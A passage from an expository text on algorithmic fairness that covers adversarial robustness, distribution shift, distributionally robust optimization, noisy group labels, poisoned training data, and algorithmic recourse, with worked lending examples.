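| Robust error, easy class | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Robust error, hard class | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Robust error, average | 25.3% | 23.0% |

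The robust cutoff lowers average robust error, as its designer intended. But it increases both kinds of error for the hard class, whose members would have been better protected without the defence.

Xu and colleagues also found large differences between classes on CIFAR-10, even though every class has the same number of images. The model misclassified 11% of cats and 2% of cars after ordinary training, and about 34% of cats and 6% of cars after adversarial training. An attack could fool the ordinarily trained model on every image, and the adversarially trained model on 83% of cats and 34% of cars. Cats lost the most accuracy and gained the least protection. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that classes differ under ordinary training and that adversarial training tends to widen the differences.

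Training against larger changes makes the inequality worse. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, varied the size of the changes used in training and tested every model against the same attack. When they quadrupled the size, average robust accuracy in one network rose from 29% to 41%. It rose from 34% to 62% for ships but fell from 12% to 8% for cats. The table above shows the same pattern, with the average improving while accuracy on the hard class falls.

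The problem has persisted in later models. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated a guaranteed minimum level of robustness for each class in 22 published models trained to resist attacks. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and the models that were more robust on average tended to have larger differences in robustness between classes.

### Remedies for unequal robustness

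Xu and colleagues' proposed remedy, Fair Robust Learning, starts with an adversarially trained model and measures each class's ordinary error and boundary error on separate data. If a class is worse than average by more than a set tolerance, the method gives that class's errors more weight and retrains the model, much like Agarwal and colleagues' method for fairness constraints.

Extra weight reduced ordinary error but did not fix boundary error. When Xu and colleagues put more weight on the boundary error for deer, fewer deer images were close to the boundary, but the model misclassified more of them outright. Training with larger changes to the input for only the weak class worked better. Combining the two methods lowered the worst class's robust error from 83% to 70% and its ordinary error from 34% to 27%, while average ordinary error rose from 15.5% to 17%.

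This is better than levelling down, because the worst class did gain. On a dataset of house numbers, the combined version lowered both the average and the worst errors. *FERD* (2025), which proposes a newer remedy, says that improving overall robustness "inevitably" creates large differences between classes. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this claim is too strong, at least about the size of the differences.

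Ma and colleagues instead add a penalty for variation in robust loss between classes. In one of their tests, the penalty produced a modest reduction of about 17% in the variance of robust accuracy, without lowering the average. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) trains a small model to imitate a larger one's predictions and adjusts the confidence of those predictions separately for each class.

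### From photographs to loan applications

Much of this research is about classifying photographs by the kind of object they show. The boundary-error calculation applies to any model with a cutoff, whether its data are pixels or incomes, and a group with more members near the cutoff is more exposed. The argument about normal distributions also applies to tabular data whenever one class is more varied than the other. In lending, however, the classes are people who repay and people who default, not groups A and B, so the consequences for each group depend on how many of its members repay and how many default.

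Suppose people who repay are the hard class in the example above. Moving to the robust cutoff would raise ordinary error from 9.9% to 13.6% in group A, where 70% repay, and from 8.5% to 10.1% in group B, where half do. Group A, the advantaged group, would lose more accuracy. The experiments on cats and ships therefore give a lender reason to check whether adversarial training harms disadvantaged groups, but they don't show that it does.

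*Fast & Fair* (2024) measured gaps between groups of people under a form of robust training. Allowing only very small changes to the input could widen the gaps. In one experiment, a larger limit on the changes narrowed every measured gap in the training data but lowered test accuracy from about 78% to 73%. With a slightly larger limit still, the gaps closed because the model stopped giving anyone the positive prediction, as would happen if a lender refused every loan.

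A small change is harder to define for a loan application than for a photograph. People can still recognize what a photograph shows if every pixel changes by 3%, but no such rule covers income, age and the number of missed payments together. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) says that attacks on tabular data need limits for each feature and checks that the altered record could exist. Research on tabular data is newer than research on images, though *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) tested more than 200 models for tabular data in finance, health care and security.

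A loan applicant can overstate her income, misdescribe the purpose of the loan or move a card balance elsewhere for a few days, but she can't easily change her age or a credit bureau's record of missed payments. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used this distinction in a test on about 396,000 loans from the platform Lending Club. Their simulated attackers could alter only features that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income, debt-to-income ratio and card balances.

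Without any defence, the attack reduced the share of defaulters that a simple statistical model caught from 76% to 65%. With adversarial training, the model caught 87% under the same attack. On unaltered applications, the AUC fell only from 0.904 to 0.898. A slight rise in accuracy is misleading, because the new model approved more people who repaid but caught 71% of defaulters, down from 76%.

However, the robustness result looks too good. The defended model ranked borrowers better under attack, with an AUC of 0.947, than when all applications were honest. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts features by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The attack also altered only the applications of people who went on to default, so the model could identify them by signs of tampering. In practice, many people who repay their loans also round up their incomes. An attack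 that made only the smallest change needed to flip each decision gives a more believable estimate. Training against it raised the AUC under that attack from 0.870 to 0.904.

The size of the changes is also questionable, because each number could move by a tenth of its range. If incomes in the data ran up to $250,000, a borrower's income could change by $25,000, while the median borrower earned $64,000. The attack could also alter income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, although the ratio depends on income. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't fully reflect what real borrowers can do or what lenders verify. They report no results by group, so their study doesn't show whether the groups were equally protected.

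Adversarial training also assumes that the right answer stays the same when the input changes. An image of a cat still shows a cat after some pixels are altered, and a borrower who lies about her debts is as risky as before. But a borrower who pays off her debts may be safer, and a model trained to give her the same prediction would then be wrong.

The direction of the change also matters, but robust error and robustness bias count a flip from refusal to approval the same as the reverse. A lender loses money if a small change to the input gets a loan for someone who then defaults, but refusals that are easy to overturn could benefit a group of applicants. An audit for unfairness should therefore count separately the people who could wrongly lose an approval.

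Data-entry errors are a bigger threat to those people than attackers are. A clerk can mistype any field, including ones the applicant can't alter, and the error can be large, such as an extra zero. Adversarial training may do little to protect against such errors. When Niewzwaag and colleagues replaced randomly chosen values with the highest or lowest in their range, the AUC was 0.861 for the undefended model and 0.855 for one trained against a standard attack.

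Random errors do less damage than the worst case, but they can affect groups just as unequally. Suppose 5% of the invented lender's applications contain a mistake that lowers the score by 0.15. The lender then wrongly refuses 6 of the 700 good borrowers in A and 9 of the 500 in B, so a good borrower in B is about twice as likely to be wrongly refused. The lender can find all 15 without a new model by checking the documents of everyone it refused with a score above 0.35.

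## Changed populations and corrupted data

A lender can check each application for errors and tampering, but it has less control over who applies next year or in the next city where it opens a branch. A model that is fair to the people in its training data can be unfair to the people it later makes decisions about, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Which changes break which definition

Suppose the invented lender uses its most accurate rule under equal opportunity, which approves 84% of the borrowers in each group who would repay. In group B, the rule approves everyone who scores 0.6 or more. The lender then uses the same rule in a second city, where group A is the same but only 200 of B's 1,000 applicants score 0.8, another 200 score 0.6, and 600 score 0.2. Every score is still correct. But the lender approves only 280 of the 400 members of B who would repay, or 70%, which is 14 points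 below the rate for A.

A change in how features relate to outcomes can have the same effect. Suppose the lender stays in the first city and the recession described earlier cuts the repayment rate to 40% among people who score 0.6. The same rule now approves 87.7% of good borrowers in A and 81.8% in B. A rule that satisfied demographic parity before the recession would still satisfy it, because approval rates depend only on the applicants' features, which have not changed.

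Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give general conditions for fairness gaps to stay the same when the population changes. The gap in approval rates stays the same if the distribution of features within each group is unchanged. The gap in equalized odds stays the same if the distribution of features is unchanged among people who share both a group and an outcome. The table applies this reasoning to four kinds of change and also covers calibration.

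| What changes | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only each group's share of the applicants | holds | holds | holds |
| The mix of features within a group, with scores still right | can fail | can fail | holds |
| The repayment rate of people with the same features | holds | can fail | can fail |
| A group's base rate, while its repayers and its defaulters each look as before | can fail | holds | can fail |

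In an example of the last row, B's base rate among the lender's original applicants falls from 50% to 40%. The lender still approves 84% of B's good borrowers, but its approval rate for B drops from 60% to 55%, and only half of the people in B who score 0.6 now repay.

The top row is the easy case, and experiments support this. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) used Adult, a 1994 dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. Women made up 10% to 30% of the training records and half of the test records, with no other change between the two. Models trained for demographic parity still predicted high incomes for women and men at almost the same rate on the test records. Their accuracy was about 78.5%, compared with 83.1% without the constraint.

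### Another state, another ward

Real populations usually differ in several respects at once. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built prediction tasks from US census surveys covering all 50 states and the years 2014 to 2018. When they trained a model on one state and tested it on the others, its accuracy and its racial gap in positive predictions varied widely, and either could rise or fall. A model whose cutoffs were adjusted to give demographic parity in the first state could still have a gap elsewhere. Enforcing parity reduced accuracy by between less than 1 and nearly 5 percentage points, depending on the state.

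Applying a model to a later year mattered less than applying it to a different place. A national model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its racial gap hardly changed, with or without a fairness method. This is encouraging, but the US economy grew in each of those years, so the result is little evidence of what would happen in a recession.

These differences raise the question of whether to enforce parity nationally or state by state. Ding and colleagues tried both when predicting income, using separate cutoffs for Black and white people.

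| | Accuracy | Gap between white and Black people |
|---|---|---|
| One national model, no constraint | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
| One national model, parity enforced nationally | 79.2% | 0.3 points |
| A model for each state, no constraint | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| A model for each state, parity enforced in each | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

The state models are one percentage point more accurate, but they had that advantage before the parity constraint, which lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points with or without separate state models. The stronger argument for working state by state is that gaps in opposite directions in different states can cancel out in a national average.

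Ding and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with results from Adult, which more than 300 fairness papers had used by 2021. In 1994, an income of $50,000 was at the 88th percentile for Black Americans and the 89th for women, so a model could be right about most of them by always predicting an income below $50,000. With a threshold near $25,000, fairness methods lost considerably more accuracy than at $50,000.

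Schrouff and colleagues found larger failures in medicine. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using patients of a remote dermatology service in two US states. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on data from that service, but 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, some skin conditions were more or less common than in the US data among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed, so none of the requirements for fairness to carry over was met.

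Schrouff and colleagues' other model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. It was trained on patients in one hospital's general units and tested on patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with lower accuracy in the general units and among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac units. The researchers then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. This cut the accuracy gap there to 0.8 points but raised it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units, because the adjustment was fitted to a pattern of errors that the cardiac patients did not share.

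They advise finding out what has changed before choosing a remedy. An analyst draws a diagram of which variables influence which, collects a small sample from the new place, and tests the variables one by one. For instance, to learn whether illnesses differ for reasons other than age and sex, the analyst reweights the two samples until age and sex match, then compares the illnesses. The test can miss changes if the sample is small, and it cannot detect changes in things nobody recorded. Even knowing what changed may not be enough. One method with a guarantee keeps only the features that behave the same way in both places, which would have left the intensive-care model with no features.

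More recent work has not removed these difficulties. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) compared several methods under simulated changes in group shares. One of them, Shifty, returns a model only if it can guarantee fairness, and at some settings it returned no model in up to 5 of 10 runs. That may be appropriate when data are scarce, but it leaves an organisation without a model. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested how methods that remove demographic information from the features perform when base rates change, and warns that removing it can create new bias. Both studies used simulated shifts, which were probably simpler than those in Colombia or the cardiac units.

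Some apparent failures may be noise. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) reports that fairness measures on eight real datasets were highly sensitive to which records were sampled. A lender that finds a gap between groups among its first hundred applicants in a new city should wait for more applicants before changing its rule. It can check approval rates quickly but must wait until the loans fall due to check repayments.

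### Training for the worst population

Instead of waiting for the population to change, a developer can train for the worst change that seems plausible. Adversarial training does this for each person's features. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) does it for the population as a whole. With θ and L as in the formula for adversarial training, and 𝒬 for a set of possible populations, DRO looks for

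min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of the average of L(x, y; θ) in Q ].

The result depends on the choice of 𝒬, the set of populations the model is trained to handle. If 𝒬 is too small, it may omit the population the model is later used on. Making it too large means training the model for populations that will never exist.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) introduces a version for organisations that do not know which group each person belongs to. In its speech recognition example, if the software works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it, so the next model has fewer recordings of that accent to learn from and works even worse. In one simulation, two groups started out equal in size and accuracy. Chance fluctuations made one slightly smaller, ordinary training then favoured the larger one,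 and after 500 rounds hardly anyone in the smaller group was left.

Their set 𝒬 contains every population that reweights the current one, P, by a limited amount:

average over P of (Q(z)/P(z) − 1)² ≤ r, with r = (1/α − 1)².

Here z is a person's data and α is the share of the smallest group that the developer wants to protect. With this r, for any group with a share of at least α, the set includes a population made up entirely of that group, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as that group's loss. Making the worst-case loss small therefore protects every such group, whoever is in it. For α = 0.2, r is 16.

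The inner maximum turns out to have a simple form. Training minimizes

C × √(average of max(L − η, 0)²) + η

over both θ and η, where C is a constant that grows as α shrinks. People whose loss is below η count for nothing, and those above it count by the square of the excess. The method therefore concentrates on whoever the model currently serves worst.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on software that suggests the next word of a tweet. Users typed tweets in either African-American or Standard American English. Among those typing the African-American tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the software from 70% to 85%. The other users did slightly worse. The researchers simulated the effects over time from these users' answers.

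They consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, and the example of the invented lender shows why. The losses are highest for the 300 people whose outcomes were unlikely given their scores, 160 in A and 140 in B. These people default with a score of 0.8 or could repay with a score of 0.2. DRO would concentrate on them, though they have little in common except being hard to predict, and would not help B in particular.

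### Group DRO and why it needs regularization

If the training records include each person's group, the developer can let 𝒬 be every possible mixture of the groups. The loss in a mixture is an average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture always consists of one group, and the aim becomes

min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average of L(x, y; θ) in g ].

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an efficient way to do this.

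1. Start with an equal weight for every group.
2. Pick a training record and compute the model's loss on it.
3. Raise the weight of that record's group, by more if the loss is high, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the record, in proportion to the group's weight.
5. Repeat with another record.

This may have no effect by itself on large neural networks. For one task, Sagawa and colleagues trained models to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. They grouped the images by hair colour and sex. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The table shows accuracy with the usual settings and with strong regularization, which here means a much larger penalty on the size of the model's adjustable numbers.

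| Training method | Worst group, training images | Worst group, new images | Average, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual settings | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 100% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Ordinary, strong regularization | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| Group DRO, strong regularization | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |

With the usual settings, the network can memorise every training image, including those in the rarest group. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so group DRO has no worst group to improve. The failure appears only on new images. Strong regularisation prevents memorising, so the network must get some training images wrong. Ordinary training puts most of those mistakes in the rare group, because that affects the average loss least, but group DRO prevents this. What the network learns about the rare group then mostly carries over to new images.

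Stopping training early had a similar effect. In a task about whether two sentences contradict each other, where the larger penalty did not help, early stopping with group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.0% to 77.7%. Simply giving rare groups more weight was less reliable. It worked nearly as well as group DRO on photographs, but on the sentence task it left the worst group with slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training did.

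Even with regularization, a model tends to perform worse on new records from a small group than on that group's training records. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the number of records from the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. In a bird-classification task where the smallest group had only 56 training images, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting C too high improved results for small groups but worsened them for large ones.

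Memorising the training data is less of a danger for a lender with a simple model and a few features, because applicants with identical records can have different outcomes and no model can fit them all. A flexible model with hundreds of features could still do so.

### Protecting the worst-off group is not the same as equality

Hashimoto and colleagues link their method to the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. This aim can conflict with the definitions of fairness that require equal rates across groups.

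The invented lender's original rule has an error rate of 24% in A and 26% in B. No rule based on its three scores can get B below 26%, so group DRO has nothing to improve. It also leaves the gaps in approval rates and wrongful refusals unchanged, because it counts a wrongful refusal and a bad loan as equal mistakes. The lender could satisfy a constraint requiring equal error rates by making 20 extra mistakes in A, which is levelling down, but group DRO gives it no reason to do so.

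Group DRO has its own weakness because it optimizes only for the worst-off group. It would favor a change that reduced B's error rate by one point and raised A's from 10% to 20%, as long as B was still worse off. This is a bad tradeoff when B's outcomes are simply hard to predict, and collecting better data on B would make more sense.

### When the group labels are wrong

Fairness constraints and group DRO both rely on knowing each person's group. Lenders often have to guess this from names or addresses, and people may not answer truthfully when asked for it.

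Suppose the invented lender's records put a random 100 members of each group in the other group. The lender enforces demographic parity on the recorded groups, approving 63% of each. It does this as accurately as possible by approving 630 of the 660 top scorers recorded as A and everyone recorded as B who scores 0.6 or more. The approval rates are equal in its records, but it has approved 69.1% of the people who really belong to A and 56.9% of those who really belong to B. The true gap has fallen from 30 points to about 12.

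Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, prove a limit on this kind of error. If a share γ of a group's members are mislabelled, and the recorded group is as large as the true one, a constraint that holds for the recorded group can be violated by at most γ for the true group. In the example, γ is 10%, and each true group's approval rate differs by about 6 points from the overall 63%.

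They offer two ways to make the constraint hold for the true groups as well. One uses DRO, requiring the constraint to hold for every group that differs from the recorded one by at most γ. The other uses a small extra dataset with both true and recorded groups to estimate how likely someone in a given recorded group is to belong to each true group. It then requires the constraint to hold for every assignment of people to groups that fits those estimates. The second method is less cautious because it rules out many of the cases that DRO allows for.

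Wang and colleagues tested both robust methods on the Adult dataset and on data from 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, after scrambling between 10% and 50% of the group labels. When they treated the scrambled labels as correct, violations of the constraints for the true groups grew as more labels were scrambled. Both robust methods met the constraints on average at every level of scrambling but made more prediction errors, with DRO making the most. The scrambling was random, whereas guesses based on names are probably wrong more often for some kinds of people than for others. A lender would need an extra dataset that reflects this.

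### Poisoned records

Poisoning is harder to guard against than random mistakes, because an attacker chooses the errors to do the most damage. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, ask how much damage is unavoidable. In their model, an adversary who knows everything about the population and the learning method replaces a randomly selected share α of the training records with anything they choose.

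Let P₀ be the smaller group's share of the population and P₁ the larger group's. For any learning method, Konstantinov and Lampert prove that there is some population and some set of candidate models for which, with probability at least one half, the method picks a model whose gap in approval rates exceeds that of the best candidate by at least

α / (2P₀P₁(1 − α)), or by 1 if that is smaller.

The chosen model is also less accurate, by about α if the smaller group is not too rare. If the adversary controls 1% of the records, the extra gap is 2 points when the groups are equal in size, 5.6 points when the smaller group is 10% of the population, and 26 points when it is 2%.

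The proof describes two populations that need different models. The adversary plants records that make the data from both look identical, so the learner can only guess which population it has, and more data of the same kind does not help.

Small groups are the most exposed because a few false records can change what the data show about them. If 100 of 10,000 records were false and all were assigned to the same group, they would make up about 2% of a group with 5,000 real members but a third of a group with 200. Equal opportunity depends on even fewer records, since it counts only the group's good borrowers.

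Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that the adversary can sometimes cause a gap of this order while the model remains as accurate as any candidate. An organisation that monitors only accuracy would not notice the gap. In experiments, Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, made several types of model much less fair by poisoning the training data, often with little effect on accuracy.

These limits describe worst cases, and two results are more encouraging. Konstantinov and Lampert show that, with enough data, some fairly natural learning methods keep the damage to about the size of these limits. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, show that randomizing some decisions can also limit the damage. Their learner may ignore the model for a random share of people and decide those cases by a weighted coin flip.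 The loss of accuracy is then at most proportional to α under demographic parity and to √α under equal opportunity. Under equalized odds, even a little poisoning can still cause a large loss. Blum and colleagues require the rule to be fair only on the poisoned records, so their guarantee covers accuracy but not equal treatment of real applicants.

Fairness constraints can make poisoning more effective. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, poisoned the training data of models with and without an equalized odds constraint. The tighter the constraint, the more accuracy the models lost. The damage came through the smallest group. The constraint forces a model to match error rates across groups, even when one group has few records, so fitting the poisoned data in the smallest group causes more mistakes about the majority. The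 poisoned models were fair on their training data, but on clean data they could be less fair than models with no constraint.

The obvious defence, discarding records that look unusual, conflicts with protecting minorities. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that records planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group with high losses. A method that discards them may also discard real people's records, while DRO may give the planted records extra weight. *Fairis* (2026) reports a related problem when several organisations trained a model together and one was malicious. Its defence reduces the influence of participants whose contributions look unusually unfair. This slightly narrowed the honest participants' gap on the German credit data, but it did not help them on the Adult data because their own data were already so unequal that the attacker did not stand out.

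Checking records against documents avoids this problem because it does not depend on what looks unusual. It also takes the least work for the smallest group, where it matters most. In the example with 10,000 records, the lender would have to verify only about 300 to find every false one in that group.

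## Algorithmic recourse: telling people how to get a different decision

Checking documents helps applicants whose records are wrong, but most people a lender refuses have correct records and may want to know what to change before they apply again. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to get the decision they want from a fixed model by changing features they can change. Someone without recourse will be refused for as long as the lender keeps the model.

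Finding recourse is an optimization problem. Let x be the person's features, f(x) = 1 an approval, and A(x) the set of changes the person could feasibly make. The best recommendation is the change a that solves

min over a in A(x) of cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = 1.

If none of the changes in A(x) leads to an approval, the person has no recourse. The lender's data don't include the cost or the set A(x), so somebody has to choose both.

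### The nearest approved applicant

Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom 2 × income + savings is at least 10, with both amounts in units of $10,000. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and savings of $20,000 scores 8, so the lender refuses her. If we measure changes by straight-line distance, the smallest change that would get her approved is an extra $8,000 in income and $4,000 in savings. An attacker looking for the smallest change that fools the model would find the same one, because the two searches are mathematically the same.

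Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people this kind of information as an explanation. A lender might tell someone that it refused a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. They call this a counterfactual explanation. It spares the applicant an account of the model's inner workings, which may involve millions of numbers. To find one, a computer searches for an alternative set of features x′ that minimizes

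λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is now the model's score, y′ is the score the person wants, and d measures how different x′ is from x. The computer raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k.

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it puts income and years of employment on a common scale. This distance also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. If income and savings each have a MAD of 1, the point that adds 0.8 to income and 0.4 to savings is at a distance of 1.2, while the point that adds 1.0 to income alone is at a distance of 1.0. The applicant would therefore hear only about her income.

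Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades, asking what would have to be different for a student to get an average prediction. At first the method produced meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. After the researchers restricted race to those two values, the explanation for one black student was that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the entrance exam and had been white. This is useless as advice, but it is evidence that race affected the prediction. They warn that an explanation that leaves race out does not show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one of many ways to change the result.

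### Deciding what people can change

Advice that people can follow must exclude impossible changes. Ustun and colleagues do this for linear models, which add up weighted features as the example does. The developer lists the permitted changes for each feature. Nobody can choose to be younger, a person can gain a PhD but not lose one, and the number of credit cards must be whole. An integer program, a standard tool for optimization with discrete choices, then finds the set of changes that would lead to approval with the least effort, using at most one change per feature. In their experiments, the program took less than a tenth of a second to find this set or prove that none existed. Repeating the search while ruling out combinations already found gives a list of alternatives, which they call a flipset.

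They measure cost in percentiles. For checking a whole model, they use the largest shift in any one feature:

cost = max over features j of |Q_j(x_j + a_j) − Q_j(x_j)|,

where Q_j is the share of people at or below a given value. A cost of 0.25 means that the person must move at least 25 percentiles in some feature. For flipsets, they use a logarithmic cost that makes progress harder near the top. Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs 6.6 times as much as going from the 50th to the 55th.

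Ordinary modelling choices can greatly affect recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained several models to predict default using data on 30,000 credit-card customers, each with a different penalty for using many features. The penalty had little effect on accuracy, but the strongest one raised the median cost of recourse from 0.20 to 0.39 and left some people with no recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had *ever* defaulted, since a past default cannot be undone. The researchers suggest replacing it with a feature that records recent defaults.

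A linear model that uses only features people can change gives everyone recourse, unless it refuses everyone. But features that people cannot change may make the model more accurate, and they are harder to manipulate, so guaranteeing recourse can reduce accuracy and robustness. For nonlinear models, Ustun and colleagues' method can be applied to a linear approximation of the model near the applicant. It may then find useful changes, but it can no longer prove that a person has no recourse.

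### When one change causes another

If the applicant's savings stay at 2, she must raise her income by 1.0 to be approved. But people who earn more usually save more. If each extra unit of income adds 0.5 to her savings, a raise of 0.8 is enough, because her savings also rise by 0.4. This takes her to the nearest approved point, although she has to act on only one feature.

Ignoring such effects can also produce advice that fails. Suppose the better job is in another city, and each extra unit of income reduces her savings by 0.5. If she follows the advice to raise her income by 1.0, her score reaches only 9.5, so the lender refuses her again. She would have needed to raise it by 1.33.

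Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera use a similar example in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) to argue that recourse should be a search over actions and their consequences. They prove that the changes named in a counterfactual explanation generally lead to the promised result only if the features a person changes don't affect any others. Their method uses a causal model in the same way as counterfactual fairness, but changes a feature the applicant could act on instead of her group. If savings equal half of income plus a personal amount, her personal amount is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If her income rises to 3.8, her savings become 1.9 + 0.5 = 2.4, and her score is exactly 10.

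The computer searches for the action that leads to approval with the least effort, taking into account how the action would change the applicant's other features. If the causal model is right, this action never takes more effort than one based on a counterfactual explanation.

A causal model also separates features that a person cannot change from those she can change only indirectly. People cannot set their own credit scores, but a score may rise when they save more. The developer must decide whether an action replaces an existing habit or adds to it. If a relative gives the applicant 1.0 in savings and she keeps saving half of any raise, she needs only 0.4 more income. If the developer wrongly models the gift as fixing her savings at 3, the calculated increase will be 0.5.

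Karimi and colleagues tested the method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man refused a loan of $1,938 over 24 months, the older approach recommended waiting six years. Theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which by their measure took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, the older approach's recommendations took 39% more effort on average for one type of model and 65% more for another.

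These reductions in effort depend on the causal model. Karimi and colleagues assumed a diagram of which features influence which, then estimated the equations from the data. If the diagram is wrong, the estimates of effort are wrong too. *Counterfactual Fairness* has the same problem, which matters here because a refused applicant may act on the advice and get nothing. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review that also covers recourse, says that no method can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. With only the diagram, a method can still find actions that succeed with high probability. Suppose the lender knows that income can raise savings, and thinks increases of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 per unit of income are equally likely. Raising income by 0.8 then has a one in three chance of being enough, raising it by 0.9 has a two in three chance, and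 raising it by 1.0 is certain to work. It seems reasonable to tell applicants about the safer option even though it takes more effort.

### Assumptions about the applicant's life

Even with a correct causal model, someone must still decide how to weigh changes to different features against each other. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the usual weightings are a poor guide to how hard a change would be for a real person. One lender's data might make an extra $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's data make it $10,000. The two lenders would give different advice to the same applicant. In the income and savings example, the advice is to raise income if both features have the same MAD. If the MAD of savings is three times that of income, adding 2.0 to savings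 counts as a change of 0.67, less than the 1.0 for income, so the advice is to raise savings instead.

The same change can also be harder for some people than for others. A new job may be easy for one applicant to find and nearly impossible for another who is caring for a relative. Percentiles do not capture this difference, and neither does the measure Karimi and colleagues used to compare a six-year wait with a smaller loan. Someone who needs the money to repair a car this month can't use advice that takes even a year to follow.

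Barocas and colleagues also point out that different actions can change a feature by the same amount but affect other features differently. "Increase your income" might mean changing jobs, waiting for a raise or working longer hours. If the model also counts length of employment, changing jobs resets it to zero, so the applicant might earn the recommended amount and still be refused. Waiting for a raise improves both features, so she might need less income than the explanation stated. The causal approach can account for these effects, but only if someone has thought to include them. A flipset can help by listing features that must not change, or by recommending a little more than the minimum.

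The model itself can also cause problems. It might favour people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more, so someone advised to stay longer could stay too long and hurt their chances. Lenders also set interest rates, so there is more than one favourable decision. The changes needed to get an expensive loan may be quite different from those needed to get a cheap one, and a lender could choose to describe whichever is more profitable. Applicants also have other goals, and one may want to leave her job for another with better health insurance, even if the model rewards staying.

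A lender could tailor its advice by learning about applicants' health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because explanations meant to give people more control would require them to give up privacy. Offering several options and letting applicants choose is better in that they know their own circumstances and need not disclose them, but the lender still has the power to decide which options to show.

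The experiments by Ustun and colleagues and by Karimi and colleagues cannot show how far real applicants can follow such advice, because both used datasets rather than people. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites work by Byrne arguing that people affected by a decision often prefer explanations that show how they could get a better outcome, but they may still be unable to use them. A convincing test would follow refused applicants for months and record what they tried, how much time and money they spent, and whether the lender then approved them.

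### A better score or a better borrower

Recourse as defined above requires only that the model's decision change, not that the applicant become more likely to repay. She could borrow 2.0 from a relative, leave it in her savings account until the lender has checked the balance, and then return it. Her score would reach 10, but her finances would not have improved.

If the advice improves applicants' scores without improving their finances, both sides can lose. For example, an applicant with a 20% chance of repaying might follow such advice, raise her score to 0.8 and get a loan. If a default loses the lender as much as a good loan earns, the lender loses on average 0.6 times the profit on a good loan, and the borrower will probably default. A higher salary, by contrast, may well make her a safer borrower.

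Some computed recommendations are plainly bad advice. Ustun and colleagues show a flipset for a 28-year-old under a model that predicts financial distress. Its changes include opening a twelfth line of credit and making a payment 60 to 89 days late. The model's weights may reflect real patterns in the data, but it is hard to believe that paying late would make anyone safer to lend to.

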